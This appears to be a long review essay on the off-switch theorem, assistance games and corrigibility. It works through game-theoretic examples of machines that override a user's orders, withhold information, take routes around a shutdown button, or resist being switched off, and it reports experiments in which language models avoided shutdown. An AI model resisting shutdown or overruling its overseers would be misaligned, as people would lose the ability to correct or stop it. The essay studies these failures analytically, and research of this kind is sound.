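It would be natural to conclude that the way to get more deference is to tell Harriet more or the machine less. Either step can backfire. In a variant of the file example there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Harriet's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

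When Harriet can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks her. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she also agrees on version 1.1, because it is worth approving on average and version 1.0 is not. Her new answers are better for type B code but worse for type A, where she now approves the case that loses 2 and still refuses the one that gains 1. The best assistant therefore runs type A without asking and consults her only about type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often.

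Garber and colleagues also prove that a less informed machine may ask less. A small example, which is not theirs, shows how. Suppose the code is routine, doubtful or dangerous, with equal probability:

| Harriet's system | Routine | Doubtful | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −1 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +1 | +5 |

An assistant that can tell all three kinds of code apart runs the routine code and asks Harriet about the rest, which is worth 2 on average. If it can't tell routine code from doubtful code, it has to treat them alike. Running both is worth more than asking about both, because Harriet would refuse both on version 1.0 for fear of dangerous code. The assistant therefore runs the doubtful code without asking her and asks only about dangerous code, and the average falls to 11/6.

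Better communication can also reduce deference if it is still incomplete. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to the machine's vocabulary takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

In some of these games, Harriet can learn from the request itself. If she knows the assistant's rule, she can infer from being asked about her files that the code is modern. To see whether this explained the odd results, Garber and colleagues studied a Harriet who ignores what a request implies, as many people might. They still found the odd results, and they also found that giving her more information could now lower the payoff. An assistant trying to help her could therefore have a reason to withhold information from her.

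In the file examples, Harriet gets a better outcome when the machine defers less. The paper explains that this can still be a concern because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what a person cares about, in which case a machine that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may be doing something she would object to. The paper also leaves open how often situations like its examples arise in practice. The examples prove that deference can fail when the person is rational, and a guarantee for a deployed system would have to rule such cases out.

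### The price of asking

Asking a question has no downside in these games, but Neth's variant of the hotel example showed that a small downside can be enough to stop an assistant from asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider what happens when such downsides add up. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would need so much attention as to be practically useless.

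Suppose a robot makes 200 small decisions a day. Each is worth 5 to its owner if it goes well, but has a 1% chance of doing damage worth 20. Asking her about a decision takes time and attention worth 1 to her and prevents 0.2 of damage on average, so the robot never asks. It does damage about twice a day, for a total loss of 40, while asking 200 questions would have taken 200 worth of her time and attention. If the possible damage were 2,000, asking would prevent 20 on average and the robot would ask every time. Taking the owner's time and attention into account makes the robot drop questions about small risks first, as long as it judges the risks correctly.

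A penalty for asking has more effect on a machine that is already certain. Without a penalty, such a machine is indifferent between acting and asking a perfectly rational Harriet. Benavoli and colleagues show that once sending messages carries a penalty, the machine never defers, even to her. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalize the machine for asking.

Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The machine proposes the −1 action and Harriet tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would have no reason to refuse. With 99 rounds left, the other action may still have positive value, so the optimal machine stays on, does nothing for a round and then proposes that action.

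They fix this by giving Harriet a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the machine off. If she still says "shut off", the machine can conclude that nothing else it might propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on. But Harriet now has to choose correctly between "wait" and "shut off", which means judging actions the machine has not yet proposed.

Over many rounds the machine may also ask her to approve whole plans, and long plans are hard to judge. If Harriet wrongly rejects 10% of good plans and the machine knows it, the machine may do better by sometimes ignoring her. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about steps small and simple enough to judge reliably. The number of questions, and the burden of answering them, then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Because making Harriet's answers reliable adds to this burden, it is hard to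 satisfy both premises at once in a long task.

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without working to prevent or provoke them. Freedman and Gleave call a machine near-corrigible if it comes close to this, like a robot that rinses a plate unasked but stops when told. In their examples, a machine that falls short of corrigibility typically pauses or becomes more cautious, and it is unlikely to go ahead with something Harriet has just rejected. These are a few hand-built cases, and Freedman and Gleave call for research that would limit how much harm a near-corrigible machine could do, but do not prove such a limit. In a comment on the work, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is accurate.

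### One button press, two explanations

These models all give the machine the link between Harriet's wishes and her decisions. In the original game the link is the function π, and in Wängberg and colleagues' model it is the pair of numbers r and s. A machine in somebody's home would have to learn the link by watching people while also learning what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot reveal both.

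Suppose the assistant proposes a hotel and Harriet presses the switch. She may be rational and value the hotel at −20, or she may be irrational, valuing it at +20 but always choosing whatever is worse for her. Both explanations predict that she presses the switch. If the irrational Harriet's preferences are the exact opposite of the rational Harriet's in every case, both explanations also predict all her other decisions, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Yet the assistant should drop the booking if she is rational and book the hotel against her orders if she is irrational.

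Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). Any reward function fits any behavior, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person wants. And if the pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p does the opposite of what p would do given the same wants. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behavior.

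Suppose the assistant in the original hotel example thinks Harriet is equally likely to be rational or perverse, whatever the hotel is worth. Deferring to the rational Harriet is worth 18, and deferring to the perverse one is worth −8, because she accepts only the bad hotels. Deferring is therefore worth 5 on average, the same as if Harriet decided by coin toss. The assistant books without asking, because that is worth 10.

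When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the rational one. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, Harriet wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and always wants exactly what she does, mistakes included.

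Their last step is a conjecture. They argue that a sensible description of Harriet would take a longer program because it would have to spell out her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

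A person's behavior can be ambiguous even when they are acting sensibly. In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The call makes sense whether she wants to win the hand or lose it. Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head might show which she wants, but only if the observer already knew what its parts stood for.

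### Are modest assumptions enough?

People infer what others want all the time. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, asks how they do this and whether AI systems could make the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People cannot have learned these beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, from observing behavior alone. The two hope that some minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

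Economists have long worked with assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares their methods with those of AI researchers. Many reward functions fit the same choices even when the person is rational, so both fields add assumptions, such as that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Experiments that change a person's surroundings can rule out more explanations, and some predictions hold under all those that remain. A machine may therefore not need to know everything about Harriet's preferences, just as the paperclip machine could choose well without knowing v exactly. But no experiment of this kind can distinguish the two Harriets, because they behave identically in all surroundings.

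A premise can also be too weak to be useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that her choices become nearly as good as the best ones over time. In general, the observer can then learn which action she prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others or how much she prefers one action to another. An assistant needs those amounts to decide whether to ask. They are the G and B in the hotel formula. They can be estimated if the learner is noisily rational in the sense of Theorem 2. But according to the paper, a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, which no one with limited abilities does.

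*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) reports a more encouraging result about a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least some threshold, which depends on how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who knows the probabilities can find the threshold by watching where the decisions switch. The observer learns nothing from clear-cut cases, because every threshold fits them, and so learns fastest when borderline patients are common.

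The method can also recover the preferences of some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor ignores part of the medical record but makes the best possible decisions with the rest, the observer can still recover the exact threshold. Under a further technical condition, this holds even if the observer doesn't know which part the doctor ignores.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one. This excludes a perverse doctor who wants patients to get the wrong treatment but always fails to bring this about. Such a doctor would produce the same records as one who wanted them to get the right treatment. The assumption is reasonable for doctors, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said someone would have to supply.

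The same assumption is harder to make about Harriet. An observer can say which of a doctor's decisions were correct because whether a patient is having a heart attack doesn't depend on what the doctor wants, but whether a hotel is right for Harriet depends on what she wants. The matching premise would be that she tends to accept what is good for her and refuse what is bad. This excludes the perverse Harriet, but it is a weaker form of the rationality premise that the theorem began with. It also would not be enough for the assistant in Neth's variant, which asks Harriet only if she is almost always right.

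## What the theorem assumes about the machine

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's idea of what Harriet might want, its reward function and its way of learning from evidence are all sound. Faults in these would matter less if Harriet always decided correctly, because letting her decide would give the best result whatever the machine believed. But a machine that expects her to make mistakes has to weigh her decision against its own judgment, so all three have to be sound.

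### A machine that takes orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, replaced the off switch with a series of orders. In each round Harriet orders one of several actions, and the machine hears the order and then chooses what to do. Every action has *features*, such as a hotel's price and noise level. Harriet's utility for an action is the sum

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

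where each φ is a feature and each θ is a weight that says how much she cares about it. Only she knows the weights. The machine estimates them from her orders so far and takes the action that its estimate favors.

*Obedience* is the probability that the machine carries out an order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much better off Harriet is, on average, with the machine than with one that always obeys. A machine must sometimes disobey to have any advantage.

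Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal machine, which averages over its whole posterior, obeys every order if and only if Harriet is rational. If she is, each of her orders was the best available action under her true weights, so the machine can discard any weights that would make one of her orders a mistake. The remaining weights all favor her latest order, so the machine obeys it. If she sometimes errs, a machine whose prior allows for her true weights eventually learns them well enough to recognize her mistakes, and from then on obeys only her correct orders. The more often she errs, the more she gains in the end, but the machine learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

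All of this assumes that the machine has a correct model of Harriet. Milli and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens when it doesn't. Averaging over the posterior takes a lot of computation, so they used a simpler machine that adopts whichever weights make her past orders most probable. When its model lacked some of the features she cared about, the machine disobeyed more than it should have, and she could end up worse off than with a machine that always obeyed. When its model contained extra, irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage still eventually reached the maximum.

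Missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose three hotels charge $80, $120 and $200 a night, and Harriet orders the $120 one because it is the only quiet one. Her machine's model includes price but not noise. A negative weight on price makes the cheapest hotel best, and a positive weight makes the most expensive best. No weight makes the middle hotel best, so the machine treats her order as a mistake, however long it watches her. If the model included noise, the order would make sense. Even an irrelevant feature, such as the color of the lobby, gives the machine another way to explain an order and so another reason to obey.

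Errors about Harriet's rationality can do less damage. If the simpler machine has a wrong estimate of how error-prone a noisily rational Harriet is, all its estimated weights are multiplied by the same factor, so its ranking of actions doesn't change. The ideal machine is more fragile because it also weighs her orders against its prior, using its estimate of her reliability. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may do better with a machine that is not optimal in theory.

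They also propose a test for missing features. If the simpler machine's model contains the right features, the machine should obey almost any first order it receives. So the machine obeys every order for ten rounds and calculates whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, a machine with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

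### A plus sign instead of a minus

A programmer can also make mistakes that this test would miss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers one of the simplest, a wrong sign in the reward function. The machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to Harriet, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only Harriet knows which. In 10% of cases the programmer has typed 2 + 52θ instead, and the machine assigns no probability to its formula being wrong.

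| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever Harriet orders. It can learn the value of θ from her orders, but its formula ranks the risky action above the safe one for either value. In half of the faulty cases, which is 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected utility. She can never get more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9. Her expected utility is therefore at most −0.6, whatever she does.

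Carey then adds a shutdown button, which Harriet can press after the machine has chosen the risky path but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty machine expects to gain 2 or 54 by carrying on, so it ignores her, and the result is still −2.5. The machine is uncertain about θ, as its designers intended, but it gives zero probability to the action being bad for her. The off-switch theorem guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if the machine gives that possibility some probability. The machine also believes that Harriet occasionally gives a random order, so it can dismiss the shutdown order as random.

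Next, the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the machine must obey that one order whatever it calculates. Harriet can now order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. A working machine takes the safe action, worth 1, and she shuts a faulty one down for 0. Her expected utility is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the machine has to pass the button. When Carey adds a route around it, the faulty machine takes that route, because Harriet might otherwise shut it down. She again loses 50 in 5% of cases, so the game's expected value is negative again.

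Carey tries two repairs. Programmers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but a working machine would then shut down too and Harriet would get nothing. They could instead make shutdown worth exactly as much to the machine as carrying on from the button. The faulty machine then accepts shutdown if the detour loses it even a little reward, but takes the detour if the machine gains a little from it, for instance by using the button's parts for something else. This guarantee is weak because a small difference in reward decides whether the machine shuts down.

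The ten-round test from Milli and colleagues would not always help either. Suppose the machine's software records a good action and a bad one under the same name, and the machine always performs the bad one. Harriet orders the good action every time, so the machine predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad action from then on.

Carey chose the 10% and the loss of 50 to illustrate the problem, so the game proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common. But people want a shutdown button for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, and a button that works only if the prior and the reward function contain no serious errors will fail in many of them. Carey therefore favors a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify rigorously, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it even when other parts are badly wrong. Carey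 thinks this is feasible but does not provide a design.

### When free information is worth having

The programmers' mistakes are not the only problem. Neth argues that even a machine with a faultless reward function might not defer. The off-switch paper compared its result with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Suppose an agent will learn which of several possible facts E is true and then choose an action f. Good's theorem is

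Σ P(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f].

The sum is over the possible facts, and each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns the fact first, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. After learning, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without learning, so it switches only if it expects to gain. In the original hotel example, the left side is 18 and the right side is 10.

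The theorem assumes that learning does not itself reduce the agent's utility or change its options or utility function. An assistant's question might change what Harriet wants, for example, but Neth sets this possibility aside. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will *conditionalize*, meaning that it will update its prior to a posterior exactly as probability theory requires.

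Designers might have good reasons to build a machine that does not maximize expected utility. They might want it to pay special attention to the worst that could happen, as many people do. In one theory of this kind, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability. The assistant thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to Harriet, and that she answers correctly 80% of the time. If it asks, there is a 40% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of −12. The expected utility of asking is 2.8, so an ordinary assistant asks. The cautious assistant values asking at

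−12 + 0.9² × 12 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.68,

because there is a 90% chance of getting at least 0 and a 40% chance of getting 10. It values booking at once even lower, at −6.5, so it switches itself off without consulting her. It refuses free information because of the small chance that her answer will mislead it. Neth notes that agents who work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse free information.

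The premise about conditionalizing is also hard to meet, because exact updating is in general at least as hard as a large class of difficult computing problems, including the traveling salesperson problem. For some continuous quantities, no program can update exactly, so real machines will approximate. They are also physical objects that can malfunction, and an advanced machine would presumably assign some chance to its own malfunctioning. Neth has proved elsewhere that an agent that assigns any chance to updating wrongly should, in some situations, turn down free information.

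Neth has shown that the guarantee fails in some situations, but these may not include the one that matters. In the original hotel example, an assistant that thought it had a 5% chance of getting Harriet's answer backwards would still expect 16.7 from asking, compared with 10 from booking at once. How often the guarantee would fail depends on the machine and the decisions it faces.

### A misleading answer

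Neth's other argument grants every premise of Good's theorem. In the variant where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, the good bookings average 45 and make up 90% of the cases, while the bad ones average −5. Suppose Harriet's answer is misleading with probability ε. The line may be noisy, or she may be lying, perhaps even to herself. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

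Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops deferring once ε is above about 1.2%, which is the limit of 98.8% accuracy given earlier. Even if Harriet misleads her assistant less often than that, an assistant more confident that she would want the booking could still stop deferring. If the range ran from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in ten thousand would be enough.

Good's theorem still holds here, because the assistant can learn from Harriet's answer without deferring to it. The theorem guarantees that the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will do as she says. Suppose ε is 2% and she says no. The assistant then estimates only about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. But it expects her to gain 45 on average if she likes it and to lose only 5 if she doesn't, so it books anyway.

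Designers could try to program the assistant to believe that people never mislead it. Neth doubts this would work, because a machine needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### The prior matters again

The shape of the machine's prior affects the guarantee when Harriet's answers are sometimes misleading, though it made no difference when she was rational. Suppose Harriet would hate the hotel and gives misleading answers 2% of the time. An assistant whose prior runs from −40 to 60 asks her, but one whose prior runs from −10 to 90 books without asking. Russell's group made the machine uncertain because nobody can write down a person's utility function correctly, but Neth points out that writing down the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard.

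Benavoli and colleagues also leave this question open. In their recipe game, they assume that the person and the machine both know the prior, though they think this is unlikely in real applications. They ask whether designers could use what is known about human preferences to choose priors that favor deferring.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) is a philosophical critique of the claim that AI systems would be hard to shut down in a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that when a person asks a machine to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if the person can express how worried they are. A machine that takes this evidence into account should often prefer to stop.

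We can try this on the assistant that wouldn't defer by keeping the error rate at 2% and adding to its prior a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hotel is dangerous and would lose Harriet 1,000. Booking at once is now worth about 38.96 and deferring about 39.62, so the assistant defers. This very small probability of disaster restores the incentive to defer, but someone had to put it into the prior. Carey's faulty machine gave the disaster zero probability, so no request from Harriet could have changed its decision.

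### Should a machine ever overrule someone?

A natural reply to all these examples is that the machine is right not to defer, because if it has good evidence that Harriet is mistaken, obeying her would make her worse off. Milli and colleagues write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual control by accident.

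The reply succeeds if the machine's model is right. Milli and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, their ideal machine never lowers Harriet's expected utility by disobeying, and that the more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually help. The child in the car is a convincing case, much like the toddler in the off-switch paper.

But a machine with a bad model would also calculate that Harriet is probably mistaken, and with just as much confidence. In the simulations with missing features, she could be better off with a machine that simply obeyed. The reply therefore holds only when someone has independent grounds to trust the machine's model, and people want an off switch largely because they lack such grounds. Milli and colleagues hope for machines that decide intelligently when to obey, but want designers to err on the side of obedience until the models are reliable.

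Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be very serious if the action were irreversible. Russell gives the example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough that people would approve, and doubted that their answers would be reliable, it might go ahead without asking.

### A machine that has finished learning

Uncertainty gives the machine its reason to defer, but learning from Harriet reduces that uncertainty. Take the machine from the earlier example, whose beliefs about U have mean 1, and suppose that learning makes them more precise without changing the mean. The incentive to defer then develops as follows:

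| Standard deviation of U | Δ with a rational Harriet | Δ with the erring Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.396 | +0.318 |
| 1 | +0.083 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.126 |
| 0.25 | +0.000002 | −0.151 |

The incentive fades to almost nothing if Harriet is rational, and turns negative if she makes mistakes, because the machine has less and less to learn from her answers while her mistakes remain. This does no harm if the machine has learned the right thing, but if it has become certain of something false, the theorem does not guarantee that it will stop.

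Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The LessWrong page *updated deference* adds that a machine that is unsure what people want might let them shut it down, since they know more about its goal than it does. But it may do better to stay on, learn everything it can from them, and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down today.

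The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it guesses between them, or makes half of each, it can expect to achieve 50% of what is possible. If it lets itself be shut down, people will pursue what they really want, and the machine should prefer this to guessing if it expects the result to score above 50% by its own standards. But it could also resist shutdown, find out which of the two is right, and then achieve nearly 100%. If people actually want something other than the three options, such as a world that isn't filled with paperclips or staples, the machine will never find out.

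*Updated deference* argues that the obvious repairs work against each other. The machine defers to people only because it thinks their behavior tracks its goal, and if their behavior does, the machine can learn the goal by watching them. Making the machine believe it can't learn this way would therefore undermine its reason to defer. If people's behavior instead fits several possible goals equally well, a more capable machine could probably serve all of those goals better than people could. And if no observation could settle what the goal is, the machine would average over the possibilities and act as if that average were a fixed objective.

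The 2022 post also includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long been skeptical of this approach. Russell replied that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He argued that with a suitably broad prior, the machine would approach the truth gradually and act cautiously in the meantime. People might object to the machine staying on to observe, for instance if it were blocking a railway line, so it would have a reason to ask first unless staying on was sure to be harmless. Russell added that even if the machine's final goal was slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, it would probably still do far more for them than they could do alone.

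Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from what they value. He said a perfect rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting but still wouldn't accept correction.

Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about misspecification, meaning whether the machine's model could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. The results on assistance games give Yudkowsky's worry some support. The machine with the missing features never learns why Harriet wants a quiet hotel, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behavior can separate a person's wishes from her biases without further assumptions. Russell's 99.9% is a reasonable reply if small errors in the model cause small losses,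 but in Carey's game a single wrong sign causes a loss of 50.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why machines with fixed goals might resist being overruled, gives another possible reason for a machine to defer. A machine can be certain what Harriet wants and still make mistakes in carrying it out. If it expects her to catch such mistakes, it still has a reason to let her stop it. This reason does not weaken as the machine learns her preferences, but it requires the machine to doubt its own competence.

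### Do trained models have beliefs and utilities?

The theorem assumes a machine with a prior, a utility function and a rule for choosing between actions. The most widely used AI systems are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adjust by rewarding good responses. No one writes a prior over human utilities into them. Neth accepts the theorem's description for the sake of argument but remarks that nothing in the transformer, the neural-network design behind these models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. The 2022 blog post makes a similar objection, that the usual way of training models has no natural place for uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that people program directly.

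A system might still behave as the theorem describes even if nobody built it that way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models act as if they hold beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. These predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

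Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways, for example as a bet at two to one or as an instruction to act if the probability was above a third. Weaker models often changed their decision when the wording changed, while the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, hardly did. This makes the theorem's assumption that the machine has beliefs more plausible than it was for earlier models.

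It is less clear which beliefs a proof would be about. Smolin and Wilder examined this in two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case depended on the line of reasoning it had happened to follow beforehand. The same model can therefore have different beliefs about the same question in different conversations, and Δ depends on those beliefs.

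The evidence that models have coherent preferences is weaker. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations kept all seven versions in order only 59.5% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, did so 80.1% of the time. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

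Ajayi and colleagues used a strict test, in which one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. But their results cast doubt on the 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge as models grow. GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering improved coherence more than size did.

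The off-switch theorem assumes a machine that tries to maximize Harriet's utility, is unsure what that utility is, and treats her pressing the switch as evidence about it. Neither study tested for this combination. A model could have accurate beliefs about kidney disease and coherent preferences of its own without meeting any of these assumptions.

Shutdown experiments are more relevant, but they can't show why a model complies. In one that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow shutdown, the two OpenAI models avoided it 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72% of the time. In a follow-up by researchers at Google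 DeepMind, three leading models always complied once the instructions explained exactly how. The theorem applies only if a model complies because it has concluded that people know something it doesn't, and these models may just have been following a clearer instruction.

One response is to weaken the assumption about the machine. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a system can usefully be said to have beliefs even if it doesn't exactly maximize expected utility. It proposes a looser definition that also covers agents who choose partly at random and agents who prepare for the worst case. This definition fits many more systems, but it also includes agents for whom Good's theorem fails, like the cautious assistant that switched itself off instead of asking Harriet.

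Neth sees this as a general dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong premises, such as exact updating and perfect access to people's preferences, lead to interesting theorems, but few real machines may satisfy them, and weakening the premises to cover many more machines leaves very little that can be proved. Some premises in between may cover almost every plausible machine and still allow a useful proof, but Neth thinks we know too little about future AI systems to say whether anyone will find them.

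## Deferring, being correctable and doing good are different conclusions

If every premise of the off-switch theorem holds, the machine prefers to let Harriet decide about one action. The theorem does not show that people can correct the machine whenever they need to, or that they are better off for having it. Each of those claims needs its own proof.

### Three meanings of "beneficial"

People who call a machine beneficial might mean that they can expect to do better with it running than with it switched off. They might mean that it does nearly as well as any machine of its capacity could, which is the standard in the theorem Russell hopes for. Or they might mean that it never causes any harm on a given list, as when engineers prove that no two airplanes collide.

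A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the best that any machine could achieve for people is 100 on average, being switched off is worth 0, and the only harm on the list is injuring someone:

| Machine | Average value | At least as good as off? | Close to the best? | Never injures anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gains 10, but injures someone 1% of the time and loses 500 | 4.9 | Yes | No | No |
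| Gains 105, but injures someone 1% of the time and loses 500 | 98.95 | Yes | Yes | No |

The off-switch theorem shows that a machine that defers to a rational Harriet never leaves her worse off than switching it off would. If only one action is possible, her decision also gives the best outcome available. But if the machine is choosing among ten hotels, she can only accept or refuse the one it proposes, so the outcome may not be the best available. The theorem also doesn't rule out any particular harm, because the machine goes ahead with anything she approves.

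The incentive to defer is an average under the machine's own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that these beliefs match the probabilities from which U is really drawn. If they don't match, the machine can harm Harriet while expecting to help her. For example, suppose the assistant believes that a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Harriet. If it has even slight doubts about her answers, it will book the hotel without asking. If hotels are really worth between −90 and 10 to her, she loses 40 on average, although the assistant has made no mistake in its reasoning.

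### Five criteria for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave researchers their standard account of what it means for a machine to accept correction. They imagine programmers who have written a first attempt at a goal, do not trust it, and want a shutdown button. Call the untrusted goal U_N, for "normal". The machine's complete utility function should meet five criteria:

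1. It gives the machine a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the machine no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the machine no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the machine a reason to build other machines, or successors to itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the machine pursues U_N.

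None of these criteria requires U_N to be good for anyone. People can stop a machine that meets the criteria, but they still have to know when to stop it.

The off-switch theorem covers at most the first three criteria, because its game contains no other machines to build, and it covers them only for a single round. Before the off-switch paper appeared, Soares and colleagues doubted that making a machine uncertain about its utility function would make it corrigible. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and who plan to express their own dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist being switched off by anyone who wanted it to stop drugging people. Although uncertain about what satisfies people, it would be certain that satisfaction is what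 counts. This is the same kind of misspecification as the wrong sign in Carey's game.

### Making a machine indifferent to its button

An obvious way to meet the criteria is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the machine, and that there is a 50% chance of someone pressing the button. The machine can reduce this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either effort lowers the value of its normal work to 9. Its expected utility is then:

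| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent a press | Try to provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

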